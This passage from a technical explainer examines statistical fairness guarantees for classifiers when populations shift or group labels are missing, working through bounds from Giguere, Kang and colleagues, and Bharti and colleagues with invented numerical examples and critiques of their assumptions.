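Large weights widen the bound, as they do in ELF. *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (Giguere, 2021) gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality. In the example, the range of the weighted outcomes grows from 1 to 2.5, so group B's one-sided margin at a 2.5% failure probability grows from 9.6 to 24 points. The upper limit on its rate is then 46.5%, compared with about 35% from separate exact limits for the two areas. The alternative version uses Student's t, which gives narrower bounds that hold only asymptotically.

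Both versions treat the weights as exact, although the old shares are estimated from the sample. With 40 of 200 cases from the countryside, a 95% interval for that share runs from about 15% to 26%, so the correct weight could be from 1.9 to 3.4. The stated failure probability doesn't include this uncertainty. Computing a separate limit for each area avoids the problem because it doesn't use the old shares, but the auditor still has to know the new ones.

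Giguere tested the algorithms on the Brazilian student records that Thomas and colleagues had used. Five fairness criteria compared men with women, and the mix of races could change after training. A racial category with a 10% share could end up with anything from 7% to 37%. For each trained model, Giguere searched the permitted mixes for the one that made the model most unfair. Models from ordinary Seldonian algorithms met the criteria on the original population, but under the worst mix they violated the criteria far more often than the 5% allowed. Shifty's models consistently met the criteria even under the worst mix. But each setting had only 25 runs, and no failures in 25 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

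The evidence on Shifty's accuracy is mixed. Giguere and colleagues' 2022 paper reports that Shifty lost no accuracy once it had enough training data. Their main experiments used the Adult census data and tested fairness between races when the proportions of men and women shifted. On the student data, Giguere had found that the best achievable accuracy was generally about 5 percentage points lower when models had to stay fair after the shift, and that Shifty's models were well below even that level.

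Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, approximately reproduced the published results. They questioned the comparison with other methods, because Shifty and its competitors used different kinds of classifier and different optimisation methods. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023) published a second attempt in the same journal, with the title prefix "¬Re", which marks a failed replication.

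A larger doubt is whether only the mix changes, as Shifty assumes. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of research on two real applications in which every aspect of the data changed between environments. In one test, a fairness correction worked in the environment where developers built the model but slightly worsened fairness in the new one. Shifty's guarantee would not cover such changes. Giguere and colleagues also warn that the guarantee may fail if the user picks the wrong attribute or too narrow a range.

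### Any population within a set distance

The certificate in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is an upper bound on the classifier's average loss in any population that is within a chosen distance ρ of the current one and has equal base rates, meaning that each label is as common in one group as in any other. The user does not have to say which shares will change. If the loss is 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the overall error rate.

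They measure distance with the Hellinger distance H. For two populations that divide people into the same cells, with shares p and q,

H² = 1 − Σ √(p·q)

The distance is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no overlap. A distance of only about 0.1 can be enough to raise a classifier's error rate from 10% to 20%.

In the simpler version, each combination of group s and label y is a cell, and only the cells' shares can change. Equal base rates mean that group and label are independent, so each new share is a product k_s·r_y, where k_s is the group's share and r_y is the label's. If E_{s,y} is the classifier's average loss in a cell, the certificate is the solution to this problem:

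maximise Σ k_s·r_y·E_{s,y}
subject to Σ √(p_{s,y}·k_s·r_y) ≥ 1 − ρ²

with the k's and the r's each adding up to 1. The constraint keeps the new population within distance ρ. Here is an invented case with two groups, two labels and ρ = 0.3:

| Cell | Error rate | Share now | Share in the worst permitted population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, label 0 | 5% | 40% | 13% |
| Group A, label 1 | 15% | 20% | 22% |
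| Group B, label 0 | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| Group B, label 1 | 40% | 10% | 41% |

The classifier currently misclassifies 12% of people. In the worst permitted population it would misclassify 22.6%, mainly because the cell with the highest error rate grows to four times its current share.

With a finite sample, Kang and colleagues replace each cell's loss with its upper Hoeffding limit and let each current share p vary within its own interval. Each of the S × C cells therefore has two intervals, where S is the number of groups and C the number of labels. If each interval fails with probability at most δ, the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − 2SCδ. For two groups, two labels and 90% confidence, 8δ = 0.1, so δ = 0.0125. The half-width for a cell's error rate is then √(ln(160)/(2n)), which is about 16 points with 100 cases in the cell and 1.6 points with 10,000.

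In the invented case, a sample of 1,000 people would contain 100 from the worst cell, and the certificate would rise from 22.6% to 38%. With 100,000 people, the certificate would be 24.1%. The increase from 12% to 22.6% comes from the permitted change in the population, so more data would not remove it.

Kang and colleagues report certificates for a small neural network trained on the Adult data. For comparison, they computed certificates for a hypothetical model with the same overall error but an equal error rate in every cell. The last two columns cover the case where the people within each cell can change as well.

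| Distance ρ | Trained model, shares change | Equal-error model, shares change | Trained model, anything changes | Equal-error model, anything changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 14.8% | 27.4% | 26.6% |
| 0.3 | 29.7% | 14.8% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.5 | 39.7% | 14.8% | 82.8% | 82.4% |

When only the shares can change, the equal-error model's certificate stays at 14.8%, because moving people between cells with the same error rate has no effect. The trained model's certificate rises as more of the population is allowed to fall in cells where its error rate is high.

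When the population can change in any way, the two models' certificates differ by less than one percentage point. This version of the certificate bounds each cell's loss using its mean and variance, without information about how the new people differ from the old ones. For any classifier with an error rate of 14.8%, the same formula gives a bound of 26.1% at a distance of 0.1, so almost all of the equal-error model's 26.6% bound comes from the distance rather than from how the model treats groups.

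These figures also appear to leave out sampling error. The equal-error model's certificate is 14.8% at every distance ρ. If Kang and colleagues had used upper confidence limits, it would have risen with ρ, because smaller cells have wider margins and the worst population would give those cells more weight.

A more basic problem is that the paper describes the finite sample behind the intervals as "the training dataset". A classifier usually makes fewer errors on its training data than on new data, so the upper limits on the losses can be too low, and the 90% guarantee doesn't hold for a certificate computed this way. The intervals for the cells' shares remain valid because they don't involve the classifier. An auditor can fix this by computing the losses on held-out data, which Kang and colleagues had because they split each dataset into training, validation and test sets.

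The optimisation's objective multiplies two unknowns, k_s and r_y, so it can have several separate peaks, although the paper calls the problem convex. Standard software is therefore not guaranteed to find the true maximum, and if it stops at a lower peak, the certificate it reports will be too small. With two groups and two labels there are only two free numbers, so an auditor can check a fine grid of values instead.

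The certificate also does not bound the gap between groups, because the average loss can be low even when one cell has a high error rate. In the invented case, the average is 12%, but the groups' false negative rates are 15% and 40%. Kang and colleagues prove that if the error rate in every cell is at most some value, the gaps for demographic parity and equalized odds are also at most that value in a population with equal base rates.

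If only the cells' shares change, an auditor concerned with error rates doesn't need this certificate. With two labels, each cell's error rate is a group's false positive or false negative rate, and these rates stay the same. An ordinary bound on the gap in either rate therefore still holds for the new population. Positive prediction rates change, because they depend on how common each label is within a group.

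The restriction to equal base rates can exclude the population the classifier serves. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants, so such a certificate would not cover the county's actual defendants. If no population within distance ρ has equal base rates, no certificate exists.

Other researchers use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's characteristics would have to move to turn one population into another. It can allow for new people who resemble the old ones without matching any of them exactly. Taskesen and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, use linear programming to bound the unfairness of a finished classifier over all populations within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the sample. A distance large enough to include the true population with high probability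 covers sampling error, and a larger one can also allow for population change, but the auditor still has to choose the distance and defend that choice.

### When nobody recorded people's groups

Auditors who lack group labels often predict them from names, addresses or other data. Even a small share of wrong predictions can hide a large gap in error rates between groups. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2022) gives upper bounds on a classifier's violation of equalized odds for this case. The bounds are tight, so they equal the worst violation possible given what the auditor knows.

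To see how such a bound works for the false positive rate, suppose the groups in the running example are only predictions. Among people whose true label is 0, the auditor has 1,000 in predicted group A, with 100 false positives, and 200 in predicted group B, with 24. Suppose 2% of predicted group A actually belong to B and 10% of predicted group B belong to A. Then 20 people are misassigned in each direction, so the true groups still have 1,000 and 200 members.

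Nobody knows which people are in the wrong group. In the worst case, the 20 who really belong to group B are all false positives, and the 20 who really belong to group A were all classified correctly. Group B then has 44 false positives among 200 people, or 22%, and group A has 80 among 1,000, or 8%. The gap is 14 percentage points, although the predicted groups differ by only 2.

In general, let w_A and w_B be the two predicted groups' shares of the people with label 0, and let f_A and f_B be the shares who are false positives in each predicted group. Let u be the share wrongly placed in group A and v the share wrongly placed in group B. The worst case in this direction is

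(f_B + u)/(w_B + u − v) − (f_A − u)/(w_A − u + v)

The formula assumes that errors in group membership are rare enough for the worst case to be possible, which requires u ≤ f_A and v ≤ w_B − f_B. The auditor also calculates the result for the opposite direction, where group A has the higher rate, and uses the larger of the two. For equalized odds, the auditor repeats the calculation for true positive rates and uses the larger of the two gaps.

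The worst-case gap depends heavily on what the auditor knows about the mistakes in predicted group membership. The data on true groups may come from a separate source without true labels, in which case the auditor knows only the overall rate of wrong group predictions. If half the population has label 0, all the mistakes might fall in that half. Then 40 people would be misplaced in each direction instead of 20, and the worst-case gap would be 26 points.

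A stronger assumption has the opposite effect. Suppose mistakes about people's groups are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, once we account for true group and true label. Each predicted group's false positive rate is then a simple mixture of the true rates r_A and r_B:

0.98·r_A + 0.02·r_B = 10%
0.10·r_A + 0.90·r_B = 12%

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.88·(r_B − r_A) = 2 points, so the gap is 2.3 points. The same observed rates fit a gap of either 2.3 or 14 points, and more data on predicted groups can't determine which is right. Bharti and colleagues say their results need milder assumptions than earlier work. The independence assumption is also doubtful in practice, because a group predictor and a classifier that use the same information, such as an address, may well make errors on the same people.

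Sampling error now affects the rates of wrong group predictions as well as the false positive rates. Suppose the auditor checked the true groups of a separate sample of 1,000 people from predicted group A and 200 from predicted group B, and found 20 mistakes in each. The worst case rises as either rate of mistakes or group B's false positive rate increases, and falls as group A's false positive rate increases. The bound therefore depends on four confidence limits, each with a 1.25% probability of failure. The exact upper limits on the two rates of mistakes are 3.2% and 15.8%, compared with observed rates of 2% and 10%. If the proportions of the two predicted groups are known, the certified bound is about 29 percentage points.

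| Treatment of group labels | 1,000 and 200 cases | 100,000 and 20,000 cases | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted groups taken as true | 9.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Worst case for wrong predictions | 29 | 15.3 | 14.0 |

In the first row, which ignores the problem, the bound approaches 2 points as the sample grows. But it bounds the gap between predicted groups, and the true gap could be seven times as large. In the second row, sampling error more than doubles the bound in the small audit and adds little in the large one. That bound cannot meet a tolerance of 10 points at any sample size unless the group predictions improve.

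Changing the classifier can reduce the worst-case gap slightly. If its false positive rate were 10% in both predicted groups, the gap would fall from 14 points to 12. Bharti and colleagues show when equalising the predicted groups' rates in this way minimises the worst-case gap. When it doesn't, they offer a different correction to the trained classifier's predictions that controls the gap directly.

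Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou consider a related problem in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). One dataset has people's outcomes and the classifier's decisions, and another has their groups. The two datasets share only a proxy Z, such as neighbourhood, and the auditor can't match individuals between them. Both must describe the same population. Within a neighbourhood z, let d be the share of people with a positive prediction and g the share who belong to group B. The share who are both must satisfy

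max(0, d + g − 1) ≤ share who are both ≤ min(d, g)

The upper limit applies because the overlap can't be larger than either set of people. The lower limit applies because two sets that together exceed 100% must overlap. Adding these limits across neighbourhoods gives the possible range for each group's positive prediction rate.

Suppose two neighbourhoods of equal size have positive prediction rates of 10% and 12%. If group B makes up 1% of the first and 95% of the second, group B's overall rate could be anywhere from 7 percentage points below group A's to 5 points above it. If group B makes up 10% of the first and 80% of the second, the range runs from 20 points below to 24 points above, which is too wide for almost any purpose. The range is narrower when the neighbourhoods separate the groups more sharply. But dividing people by a finer proxy, such as street instead of neighbourhood, leaves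 fewer cases in each part, which widens the confidence intervals for d and g.

These methods are mainly useful when the auditor can't connect group labels to the classifier's results. Suppose the auditor has checked the true groups of 1,200 people, and all of them also have true labels of 0 on record. The auditor can then run the classifier on them and compute an ordinary bound, which is 9.1 points instead of 29 with the running example's counts. An auditor with money for a survey will therefore usually get a tighter bound by asking people in the audit sample for their group than by measuring the group predictor's mistakes on other people.
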